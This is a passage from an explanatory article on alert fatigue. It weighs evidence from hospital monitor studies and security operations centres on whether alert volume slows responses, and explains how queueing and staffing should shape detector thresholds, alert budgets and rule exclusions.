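| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 2.8 min (1.9–3.8) |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 5.3 min (4.0–6.7) |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.5 min (4.3–12.7) |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min | 7.7 min (6.3–9.1) |
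| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min | 11.5 min (9.6–13.3) |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min | 15.6 min (11.0–20.1) |

In both settings, the two higher groups differed significantly from the lowest group but not from each other.

Most of these response times are for alarms that needed no action. Only 12.9% of alarms about a patient's condition were actionable in intensive care, and only 1.0% on the ward. At that rate, about four of the 428 ward alarms in the table needed action. The results are therefore evidence of how quickly nurses go to check an alarm, but only weak evidence of how long a child in danger waits.

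### What the modelled times mean

The modelled times come from an accelerated failure-time model. The name comes from tests of how long machine parts last, with the nurse's arrival here taking the place of a part's failure. The model assumes that exposure stretches every wait by the same factor:

wait with high exposure = stretch factor × wait with low exposure

A factor of three turns a one-minute wait into three minutes and a ten-minute wait into thirty. Comparing the highest exposure group with the lowest, the model's factor is about 3 in intensive care and 2 on the ward. The observed waits do not fit a single factor:

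| 80 or more alarms compared with 0–29 | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled factor | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Observed, median | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Observed, 75th percentile | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Observed, 90th percentile | 1.7 | 2.6 |

On the ward, the typical response was no slower after 80 alarms than after a few. Only the longer waits grew, and they may come from very few occasions. If a nurse is away for an hour and the monitor goes off a dozen times in the first ten minutes, one late visit ends a dozen long waits. In the top ward group, about a fifth of the 58 waits lasted between 58 and 70 minutes, which one or two absences could explain. The 58 alarms therefore give much less information than 58 separate visits would.

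Bonafide and colleagues presented the work as exploratory. They chose the three exposure groups after seeing how unevenly alarms were spread across patients, and had too few nurses and patients to adjust for differences between them. They also dropped 108 alarms because filming ended before the nurse arrived. A Kaplan–Meier curve can include such unfinished waits, and leaving them out probably makes the responses look a little faster than they were.

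### A larger study with a different result

In 2017 Bonafide and colleagues published a larger study in *JAMA Pediatrics*. They filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours in one inpatient unit of the same hospital. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one every 11 hours. With more data, the researchers could adjust for several characteristics of the patient, the nurse and the alarm. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that after this adjustment, the number of alarms in the previous two hours had no measurable effect on response time.

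This is better evidence for the ward than the 2015 result, because the sample was larger and the analysis accounted for other explanations. It doesn't retest the result for intensive care, where the first study found the larger increase.

The researchers suggested that exposure over months or years might matter more than exposure over two hours. Some of their other results fit this idea. The hospital's own summary, CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports that nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster, and that responses became a little slower with each hour of a shift. But experienced nurses may also have learnt which alarms can wait, and nurses late in a shift may be tired or know their patients better. The researchers did not change anyone's long-term exposure, so their suggestion remains a hypothesis.

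Nurses responded to the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. The average for alarms in general was seven minutes according to the hospital and 10.4 minutes according to HealthExec, and one of these figures is probably an estimate from the model. Slow responses to most alarms may therefore reflect good judgement about which ones matter. Nurses could hardly have answered every alarm, because each patient's monitor went off about 21 times an hour, and a separate two-minute visit for each alarm would have taken 43 minutes of every hour for one child.

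In a commentary quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, the nursing researchers Azizeh Sowan and Charles Reed found the response times worrying. They called them "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital and expected worse in hospitals with fewer resources. Their concern is reasonable because an average over at most 50 alarms can hide a rare dangerous delay. Even if nurses had answered all 50 promptly, the true share of slow responses could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three (3 divided by the sample size).

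The labels may also exaggerate the nurses' skill. In the 2015 study, an alarm was actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. A nurse who arrives within 30 seconds may find a child short of oxygen and treat the problem, but after ten minutes the child may have recovered, and reviewers may then label the same alarm nonactionable. If the 2017 reviewers used a similar rule, some alarms could have counted as actionable partly because the nurse responded quickly. Reviewers can reduce this bias by labelling each alarm from the monitor's readings before they see when the nurse arrived.

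### Other reasons for a slow response

A confounder affects both the number of alarms and the response time, making them rise together even if neither affects the other. Nurses' workload is one, because when several patients get worse at once, monitors go off more often and nurses have less time to answer. Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, ran simulated heart emergencies in six units of three hospitals and found slower responses when nurses felt busier. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, mentions a study in which staff responsible for more than 40 patients' monitors took significantly longer to identify serious heart rhythm problems.

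A slow response can also cause false alarms. A loose sensor may keep setting off alarms until somebody fixes it, so a patient whose nurse is away for an hour will have a high alarm count. In a study like the one from 2015, the high count would then appear to explain the nurse's absence.

The patient's condition can have a similar effect. A nurse may know that a child with long-term lung disease often has brief, harmless drops in oxygen. That child will have many alarms and slow responses, even if the nurse is no slower with anyone else. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed the rooms of ten infants in a Dutch newborn intensive care unit for about 2,400 hours and recorded 5,451 critical alarms. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms. Nurses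 responded faster to unstable infants and slower to those with chronic illnesses.

Joshi and colleagues did not test whether earlier alarms slowed the nurses. In their data, alarm volume alone does not seem to explain the responses, though ten infants are too few to settle the question. The infant with the fewest alarms, 75 in 126 hours, also had the lowest share of prompt responses, at 8%, compared with 12% for the infant with the most alarms, 1,573 in 279 hours.

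The odds of a prompt response also rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Half of the low-oxygen alarms with no nurse in the room lasted ten seconds or less, so many of them ended before anyone could have walked there. Nurses could check their handheld devices and wait to see whether the problem passed. A study that counts every such wait as alarm fatigue will overstate the fatigue.

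Staffing is easier to record but just as important. In the 2017 study, nurses with one patient responded faster than those with more. The 2015 analysis could not adjust for this, and it counted only the alarms of the patient in question, although a ward nurse with four patients might have heard many more from the other three. Nurses interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* said that staffing ratios and the severity of a patient's illness affected how quickly nurses respond.

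The choice of patients also limits what the 2015 results can show. When they had alarm records, Bonafide and colleagues first approached nurses whose patients were in the top quarter for alarms over the previous four hours. This gave them enough high-exposure cases, but the patients were not typical. A parent also had to give consent in person. In the 2017 study, nurses responded more slowly when family members were at the bedside, perhaps because a parent could call for help. The 2015 recruitment may therefore have favoured patients for whom a slow response was more likely and less risky.

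### Evidence from other hospitals

Few other field studies have tested the effect directly. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) identified nine studies of response times to hospital monitors, but only two tested whether response time was related to alarm burden. One was the 2015 study. In the other, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients in the highest quarter for total alarms and 45.4 seconds for those in the lowest. The number of false alarms had no measurable association with response time, which suggests that the slower responses had more to do with workload or the patients' condition than with distrust of the monitor.

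*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments and measured the time until staff confirmed an alarm at the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. An increase of 128 alarms per hour added one second to the median for severe alarms, while an increase of only 4.8 per hour added one second for less severe ones.

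Technical alarms, such as those for a loose sensor, rose from about 100 an hour at 5am to 350 in the afternoon. An increase of 250 an hour would add about two seconds to the median time to confirm a severe alarm and 52 seconds for the others. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to severe alarms and let the others wait. But the researchers could not tell true alarms from false ones, and staffing rose and fell with alarm volume, which may have hidden part of the effect. Confirmation times also don't measure how soon staff treated the patient.

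*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not how quickly they responded. It covered 112 primary care clinicians and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower, even after adjusting for how ill the clinician's patients were. The number of visits a clinician handled had no measurable effect.

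They also tracked how often clinicians accepted six newly introduced reminders and found no decline over time. This is some evidence against the idea that long exposure dulls people's responses, although they cite another study in which responses to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Whether people keep responding to an alert may depend as much on its content as on how long it has been in use.

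*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) is good evidence that nurses find frequent alarms exhausting, but it can't show how many minutes the alarms add to a response. It reviews 13 articles published between 2015 and 2025, and much of the evidence is nurses' own reports. In one article, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to staff silencing or ignoring alarms. The reviewers included articles regardless of quality and excluded research on patients under 18, which ruled out both Philadelphia studies.

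### Evidence from security teams

No published study appears to link measured alert volume in a working SOC to response times for real incidents. Writers on security sometimes cite the hospital results instead. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), a paper on cyber defence in submarines, cites the 2015 study as evidence that false alarms measurably slow the response to "true events". Most of the alarms in that study needed no action, and the later study found no effect of recent exposure.

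The closest field evidence from SOCs concerns a different change, the adoption of an AI assistant for analysts. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, so that anything affecting both groups equally, such as a new kind of attack, cancels out. Three months after adoption, the time to resolve a case had fallen by about 30% relative to non-adopters. The result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers, who work for Microsoft, acknowledge that adopters may have hired more analysts at the same time.

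A study of 95,522 cases could not measure the delay that false alerts cause, because it timed each case from when an analyst first opened it and so left out the wait in the queue. It also excluded cases that took more than 12 hours to resolve and did not test the effect of alert volume. With arrival times and a reliable label for real incidents, the same method could be used to compare organisations whose alert volume fell with similar ones whose volume did not.

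Other SOC research has similar gaps. *SherAgent* reports hundreds of high-priority alerts a day at one SOC and how many minutes each takes to check, but not whether checks take longer on busy days. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a university SOC, the time to close a case includes interruptions from other alerts and handovers between shifts. Analysts also chose which cases to bring to the assistant, so the sample may not represent the queue. Only one of the 11 detection systems examined in *After the Breach* (2024) took analysts' time into account.

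Sudden surges in alerts might offer a natural experiment. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that surges cause the most serious overloads, but it forecasts them and does not measure responses. Surges caused by attackers are hard to interpret because the alerts themselves change and analysts may be on their guard. A surge from a misfiring rule would be a cleaner test because its timing should not depend on attacks. Researchers could compare how long unrelated alerts waited just before, during and after the fault.

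### A design for a field test

A stronger test would change alert volume on purpose, in an order set by chance. Suppose a company has four SOC teams with separate queues. All four start with the usual alerts, and every four weeks one randomly chosen team switches to a reduced set. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design:

| Team | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
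|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usual | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| B | Usual | Usual | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| C | Usual | Usual | Usual | Reduced | Reduced |
| D | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Reduced |

Comparing teams in the same weeks accounts for busy periods that affect everyone, and comparing each team with its own earlier results accounts for lasting differences between teams. Managers need to keep staffing steady, because they might otherwise cut a shift when the queue gets lighter. Each period should last weeks, because analysts who have distrusted a detector for years may not change their habits quickly. A SOC with only one queue could alternate between the two sets in a random order, though it would have no other team to compare itself with.

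Real incidents are too rare to measure the result, so the test requires staff to run harmless imitations of attacks, called injected incidents, at random times. Segall and colleagues did the equivalent with 128 simulated heart emergencies in hospital patient care units.

In a SOC, a separate team could log in to a test account from an unlikely country or run a harmless script that behaves like malware. The team should prepare many scenarios and randomly assign them to periods with the usual number of false alerts or periods with fewer, so that one condition doesn't get all the easy ones. Analysts should know that tests take place but not when. A supervisor who knows the schedule must be ready to stop the analysts before they disconnect a working system or neglect a real attack.

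The number of test incidents needed depends on how much response times vary. Suppose the spread is moderate, with one wait in ten at least 3.6 times the median. After allowing for differences between teams and between periods, the design above needs about 220 test incidents, or just under three per team per week, for an 80% chance of detecting a halved response time. Detecting a reduction of one third would take about 640, or eight per team per week, and more if waits within the same team and month tend to be similar. Too many tests would raise the share of true alerts, which could change how analysts work.

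The researchers should choose one main outcome and write it down before the first team switches. A good choice is the time from a test incident's first alert to an analyst's correct decision to escalate it. Incidents that nobody has escalated after eight hours should stay in the analysis, recorded as taking more than eight hours.

The share of all alerts that staff answer is a poor outcome measure, because it can rise when unnecessary alerts are removed even if staff answer no more of the actionable ones. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) gave 18 alarms to each of 15 people in a simulated hospital unit and 11 to each person in another group. Both sets contained the same eight actionable alarms, and the seven that the researchers removed needed no action. The first group dealt with 69% of its alarms, or about 12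 per person, and the second with 87%, or about 9.5 per person, so both groups could have answered all eight actionable alarms.

The test also has to check whether the reduced set of alerts misses incidents. In a randomised trial described in the 2016 systematic review, a lower oxygen alarm limit for patients recovering from surgery cut alarms by 61%, but 6% of those patients had low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% under the usual limit. In a SOC, test incidents should start as activity that the detectors have to find, not as alerts placed directly in the queue, so that any incident the reduced rules fail to flag counts as missed.

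The SOC should also store the alerts that analysts no longer see and have someone outside the four teams review them promptly. The plan should state in advance how many missed incidents would end the trial. About 110 of the 220 test incidents would fall in reduced periods. Even if the detectors flagged all of them, the true share missed could be nearly 3% for the kinds of attack that the scenarios imitate, and higher for other kinds.

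## Choosing an alert threshold by time as well as error rate

Most detectors give each event a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more missed incidents. Teams usually choose a threshold by comparing the harm from a false positive with the harm from a miss. This comparison doesn't account for how busy the team is, so it can lead to a threshold that leaves real incidents waiting in a queue until it is too late to stop them.

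### The expected-cost threshold

Suppose the score is the probability that an event is an attack. An alert wastes effort if the event is harmless, and silence is costly if it is an attack. The two expected costs are equal at this probability:

threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use this formula to decide which alerts analysts should escalate. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, analysts should escalate any alert with at least a 9.1% chance (1 ÷ 11) of being an attack.

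Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, used the same kind of reasoning to compare whole detectors. For a team that responds to every alert, the expected cost per event, counted in false positives, is:

expected cost = C × base rate × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Here C is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false positive. They set it at 500 and took the base rate from a 1998 test that imitated traffic at an Air Force base, with 43 intrusion attempts among 660,000 network sessions in a day. For three settings of one detector, the formula gives:

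| Sensitivity | False positive rate | False positives per day | Intrusions missed per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.002% | 13 | 17.2 | 8,613 |
| 66% | 0.005% | 33 | 14.6 | 7,343 |
| 72% | 0.015% | 99 | 12.0 | 6,119 |

The 72% setting is the cheapest of these, and Ulvila and Gaffney found it the best for that network.

### What a fixed cost leaves out

At the 72% setting, the detector raises about 130 alerts a day, 31 of them true. If each takes five minutes to check, they take about 11 hours in total, which one analyst on duty at all times could handle. At 20 minutes each, they take 43 hours, and the queue grows every day. The 72% setting has the lowest cost of the three under the formula in both cases, even if a manager quadruples the cost of a false positive to allow for the longer checks.

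The formula fails here because it treats every false positive as equally harmful. In the earlier queueing example, one extra false alert delayed other alerts by a total of ten minutes when the analyst had time to spare and 11 hours when the analyst was busy, so no single value of C can be right for both teams.

The formula also counts every detected attack as stopped, however late the response. Ryu and Rhee (2008) argued in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems Under a Resource Constraint* that earlier models can exaggerate a detector's benefit because they assume that a security officer answers every alarm at once and so prevents the damage. Their framework finds the best setting when officers can inspect only a limited number of alarms, given the rate of intrusions and the costs of intrusion and inspection. A firm can also use it to judge whether hiring more staff is worthwhile.

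Medical researchers have made a similar correction. Their usual measure, net benefit, subtracts the harm of treating false positives from the benefit of treating true ones. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) recalculated it for a hospital with only three free intensive care beds. The shortage reduced the benefit of a model that recommends patients for those beds, and it changed the best strategy for allocating the beds.

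### Counting the incidents stopped

A measure that includes time is:

share of incidents stopped = sensitivity × probability of a response before the harm is done

Suppose a lone analyst checks 12 alerts an hour, and an incident does its damage one hour after the alert. In the simplest queue, the probability that the analyst finishes a check within D hours of the alert's arrival is 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)D), where μ and λ are again the hourly numbers of checks and alerts. The table compares two detectors. Its last two rows assume two incidents a day and Ulvila and Gaffney's cost ratio of 500:

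| | 80% detector | 90% detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Alerts per hour | 8 | 11.5 |
| Alerts checked within an hour | 98% | 39% |
| Incidents stopped | 79% | 35% |
| Daily cost, ignoring delay | 390 | 374 |
| Daily cost, counting late responses as misses | 405 | 920 |

The usual method gives the 90% detector a slightly lower cost than the 80% detector, but when late responses count as misses, its cost is more than twice as high. A detector with 90% sensitivity would stop at least as many incidents as the 80% detector if it produced no more than about 9.9 alerts an hour. For this team, the extra ten points of sensitivity therefore justify about two more alerts an hour, but not three and a half.

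The answer changes with the deadline and the number of analysts:

| Time until harm | One analyst, 80% detector | One analyst, 90% detector | Two analysts, 80% detector | Two analysts, 90% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 51% | 11% | 75% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 79% | 35% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 78% | 80% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 88% | 80% | 90% |

With one analyst, the 90% detector stops more incidents than the 80% detector only if the deadline is longer than about 4.4 hours. With two analysts, it stops more at every deadline in the table. A manager should therefore choose staffing and the threshold together. Hiring a second analyst but keeping the 80% detector would raise the share of incidents stopped within an hour by only one or two percentage points, and the manager might conclude that the hire was a waste of money. Hiring the analyst and switching to the 90% detector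 would raise that share from 79% to 90%.

Choosing the deadline is harder than doing the calculation. In the Capita case, the attacker was using an administrator account about four hours and 20 minutes after the alert, which is almost exactly the deadline at which the two detectors perform equally well for a lone analyst. The deadline also has to leave time for containment. If disconnecting a device takes 20 minutes, an analyst with an hour to stop an attack has only 40 minutes to reach a verdict.

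Real incidents also vary in how long they take to cause harm. If the time until harm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the probability that the analyst finishes before the harm occurs is (μ − λ) ÷ (μ − λ + 1). The 80% detector then stops 64% of incidents and the 90% detector 30%. Both figures are lower than with a fixed one-hour deadline because many incidents now cause harm within minutes.

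The choice between the two detectors matters less if alerts are ranked well. Suppose the 90% detector's 11.5 alerts an hour include the same eight that the 80% detector would raise, and the analyst always takes those eight first. Those alerts wait about 14 minutes on average, and the analyst stops 78% of incidents by handling them alone. The other 3.5 alerts an hour wait nearly six hours on average, so they add little when the deadline is one hour. But they do little harm, and some may reveal slower attacks.

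### A test in a radiology department

Hospitals have tested this kind of calculation against recorded times. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied software that looks for blood clots in chest scans and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologists' queue. They compared 4,694 scans from before its introduction with 6,558 from afterwards, and timed each patient with a clot from the end of the scan to the first report:

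| | Before | After | Time saved (95% interval) | Saving predicted by the queueing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

The software had the same error rates at all hours, so the difference in time saved is probably due to workload. Given the reading and arrival times, three radiologists on duty would be busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% at other times. When there is hardly any queue, moving a scan to the front saves almost no time. In the model, adding a fourth radiologist in working hours would reduce the saving to nearly zero.

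Thompson and colleagues also used the model to test different thresholds. As the software flagged more scans, the time saved for patients with clots rose, levelled off and then fell. If the software flags every scan, they all have the same priority and nobody gains. The threshold that saves the most time is therefore somewhere between flagging no scans and flagging all of them, and exactly where depends on the department.

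The agreement between the model and the records is encouraging but not conclusive. The records did not show how many radiologists were available, so the figure of three came from the staff. The researchers dropped 5,327 of the 16,579 scans because the recorded times put the report before the end of the scan. The comparison is also between different years, and the later period included much of the covid-19 pandemic. The two savings differ by about 19 minutes, with a margin of error of about 21 minutes.

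### Recall within an alert budget

Many teams don't know their deadlines well enough to calculate the share of incidents stopped. A simpler method is to set an alert budget and count how many incidents a detector finds within it. The budget is the number of alerts, or false alerts, that the team can check in a given period. A team can derive it from a response target with the same queueing formula. To finish 95% of checks within an hour of the alert, the lone analyst can receive at most nine alerts an hour. For a 15-minute target the budget is almost zero, because in the simplest model one check in 20 takes longer than 15 minutes even without a queue.

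*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares detectors under daily budgets for false positives in a simulated company with 200 people, 343 devices and about 415,000 logged events a day. Canale sorted each detector's alerts by score and worked down the list until the false positives reached the budget. The recall within that budget is the share of attacks found by that point, before any language model filters the alerts.

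The simplest detectors were signature rules, which compare each event separately with 29 known-bad patterns. Fusion methods combine weak signals about the same person or device. Rarity-weighted fusion gives less weight to rules that fire often, and graph fusion also passes part of each signal's weight to linked people, devices and programs. Tuned versions have exceptions for harmless activity that often triggers a rule.

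| Detector | Attacks found at its own setting | False positives per day at that setting | Attacks found within 10 false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rules | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Graph fusion, untuned | 76% | 688 | 18% |
| Correlation rules, tuned | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion, untuned | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Graph fusion, tuned | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Signature rules had slightly higher sensitivity than tuned graph fusion. But they found only 1% of attacks when limited to 100 false positives a day, while tuned graph fusion found 65% when limited to one a day. A team with time for ten false positives could find almost no attacks with the signature rules, because it couldn't distinguish the true alerts from thousands of others.

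Canale then multiplied the people and traffic by ten and kept the budget at ten false positives a day. Recall for a detector that combines signature rules with fusion fell from 62% to 32%. This shows that a detector that suits a small network may need better ranking, or a larger false-positive budget, on a big one. It is not a forecast, because a company that grew tenfold would probably also hire more analysts.

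These figures are somewhat optimistic because Canale found each cut-off using the correct labels for the same simulated data, which a real team would not have. When he fixed the cut-offs in advance, the tuned fusion methods lost at most one point of recall and the tuned rules lost eight. But the budget no longer held reliably, and the better detectors each exceeded ten false positives a day in two to four of the seven test runs.

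A limit on false positives also doesn't count the time spent on true alerts. Tuned graph fusion can spread one attack over several people and devices, and an analyst has a separate file to open for each. When the limit was instead the ten highest-scoring files a day, graph fusion found 46% of attacks and tuned rules found 25%. Ten files could not have covered all of the simulation's attacks, which numbered about 35 a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face.

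The simulated company also had ideal records, with every system logged and every account matched to its owner. The detectors did much worse on attacks unlike those Canale had in mind when he tuned the rules. On ten attack types he wrote afterwards, recall fell from 97% to 30% for tuned graph fusion and from 85% to 22% for tuned rules.

Results on real logs were weak. In 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included a staged attack, only one alert found any of the attackers' activity within a limit of 100 false positives a day, and it covered 19 of the 169 recorded cases. Those logs came from a single source, so fusion had no data from other systems to combine with them. In data from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, graph fusion detected all three labelled attacks within minutes, but with 109 false positives a day. No detector found any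 of the three within a limit of ten false positives a day. The simulation is good evidence that a limit on false positives can reverse the ranking of detectors, but not that a real company would catch 71% of attacks.

### Costs outside the queue

None of these measures covers work that staff neglect while they check alerts. With the 80% detector, the lone analyst has about 20 minutes of every hour free to improve rules or search for attacks that raised no alert, but only two and a half minutes with the 90% detector.

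The best field evidence of such displaced work comes from Chicago, where police used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) compared emergency calls in districts that received the system at different times with calls in districts that did not. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

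The delay depended on how busy the police were. In an earlier draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) reported that dispatch times rose by 27% on days when a district had fewer officers on duty than usual and by 14% on better-staffed days. For each additional ShotSpotter dispatch in a district, the average dispatch time for other urgent calls there that day was about six seconds longer. Each day, the system sent officers out about 70 times across the city, which took roughly 75 hours of their time.

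These delays came from all ShotSpotter alerts, true and false, and the share that were false is uncertain. The 86% in ABC7 Chicago's *No crimes reported by Chicago police after 86% of ShotSpotter gunfire alerts* may include cases where someone fired a gun and left before officers arrived. The police told the station that the system had detected hundreds of shootings that nobody would otherwise have reported.

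Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024. According to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, response times for the most urgent calls then fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that had had sensors, about twice the drop elsewhere. The difference of about two minutes is close to the delay in arrival that Topper and Ferrazares had estimated in their draft. Robert Vargas, who wrote the Chicago report, acknowledged that it was not meant to "establish definitive causation" (Axios, *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report*, 2026). The company behind ShotSpotter objected that he should have looked at calls about gunfire instead of all emergency calls. That would be a fair way to test whether the system helps with shootings, but it would leave out any delay that alerts cause to other calls.

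Medical triage software can have the same side effect. A simulation in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) showed that moving some patients up the queue can delay others who have an equally urgent condition that no software checks for. An evaluation will miss this delay if it measures waiting times only for patients whose condition the software looks for.

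Staff turnover also affects which threshold is best. If one of two analysts resigns, the share of incidents stopped within an hour falls from 90% to 35% with the 90% detector, but only from 80% to 79% with the 80% detector. A team that expects vacancies should choose a threshold that its remaining staff can handle, or raise the threshold as soon as someone leaves. If heavy alert loads make people more likely to resign, a low threshold could itself contribute to a staff shortage.

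False positives can also harm people outside the team. A bank may block an honest customer's payment, and police may search someone who happens to be near a loud noise. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI systems, reports that Chicago settled a class action in August 2025 by agreeing that a ShotSpotter alert alone does not justify a stop or pat-down. A manager could count these harms when weighing false positives, although they are hard to quantify and may not fall on the organisation. They don't shrink when the team has spare time, so a team with no queue may still need a limit on false positives.

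### Why error rates still matter

A buyer comparing two detectors needs figures that don't depend on the seller's test site. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are better for this than the share of incidents stopped or the time saved, because they don't change with staffing. The share of incidents stopped can change when an analyst goes on holiday, and the radiology software's time savings varied with the time of day within one hospital. The error rates also help to locate a fault. A fall in incidents stopped could come from a worse detector or a longer queue, and you can tell which only from the error rates.

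The names of error rates can mislead because "detection rate", like "false alarm rate", is ambiguous. Erbacher found the term "detection rate" used to mean sensitivity, precision, and the share of harmless events that a detector correctly lets pass. Error rates can also vary between sites because harmless activity differs. In one of Canale's tests, a malware detector wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with programming tools represented in its training data, but 29.9% of those built with other tools.

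The seller should therefore publish sensitivity and the false positive rate at several thresholds, and the buyer should check them on its own events. The buyer can calculate the alert load at each threshold from those rates and its event volume. It can then use that load, along with its checking times, staffing and deadlines, to work out the share of incidents stopped. Only this last calculation needs repeating when someone joins or leaves the team.

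## Cutting alert volume and counting the incidents lost

Besides raising the threshold, a team can give people fewer alerts to check by writing exceptions into its detection rules, ranking alerts and leaving the lowest unchecked, or letting a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) close alerts before anyone sees them. In each case, the team can easily measure the time saved, but counting the incidents lost is much harder because nobody checks the alerts that were filtered out.

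### Suppression

When a rule keeps flagging something harmless, an engineer can add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. For example, one public rule detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks in Windows. The Defender antivirus program deletes and recreates its own tasks whenever it upgrades, so every upgrade raised an alert until a maintainer added an exclusion.

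Suppressing alerts can save a lot of checking time. Canale simulated a company and had software learn, during a 12-hour warm-up, which rules fired on which people and devices during harmless activity. The software then suppressed those combinations. For one set of rules, false positives fell from 4,310 to 62 a day, while the share of attacks found fell from 69% to 60%. Suppression therefore removed 99% of the false positives but missed about 13% of the attacks that the rules had been catching. At five minutes each, 4,310 alerts would take about 360 hours a day to check, so this was clearly a good trade.

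Those exclusions were new, but exclusions in real use can stay in place for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran followed nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations copy. In 8,234 revisions to the rules' logic, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 ended up wider.

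An estimated 89.9% of exclusions were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three (Kaplan–Meier). These figures may be too low, because the program that tracked removals compared how many exclusions a rule had, without checking which ones they were. In one rule with 27 exclusions, three seemed to have been removed, but maintainers had only rewritten them slightly.

Adding an exclusion is easy because the person doing it has the noisy alert in front of them and knows why it is harmless. In many rules it takes only a few new lines, and the noise stops at once. Removing it later is harder, because someone has to find out why it is there, whether the harmless program still runs, and whether anything now depends on the exclusion. Teams rarely assign anyone this work, which goes unnoticed unless a mistake brings the noise back.

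An exclusion also stops the alerts that might have prompted someone to review it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran offer this as a likely explanation but did not test it. It fits their data, in which about three quarters of removals happened within a year and almost none after two. Maintainers did not seem to prioritize the exclusions that mattered most. For 71 exclusions, the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique, and 63 of these exclusions were still in force, about the same share as for the others.

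The study can't show how many incidents the exclusions hid, because a collection of rules contains no alerts or attacks. Many old exclusions are surely correct, but an organisation that copies the rules also copies exclusions for software it may never have used. One maintainer attached a note to a broad exclusion asking each organisation to narrow it to the applications it runs, and the broad version has stayed in the public rule for three and a half years.

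Later checks may also miss what an exclusion hides. According to Microsoft's documentation, the company's AI agent for sorting reported emails does not classify alerts that suppression rules have removed.

### Ranking alerts by risk

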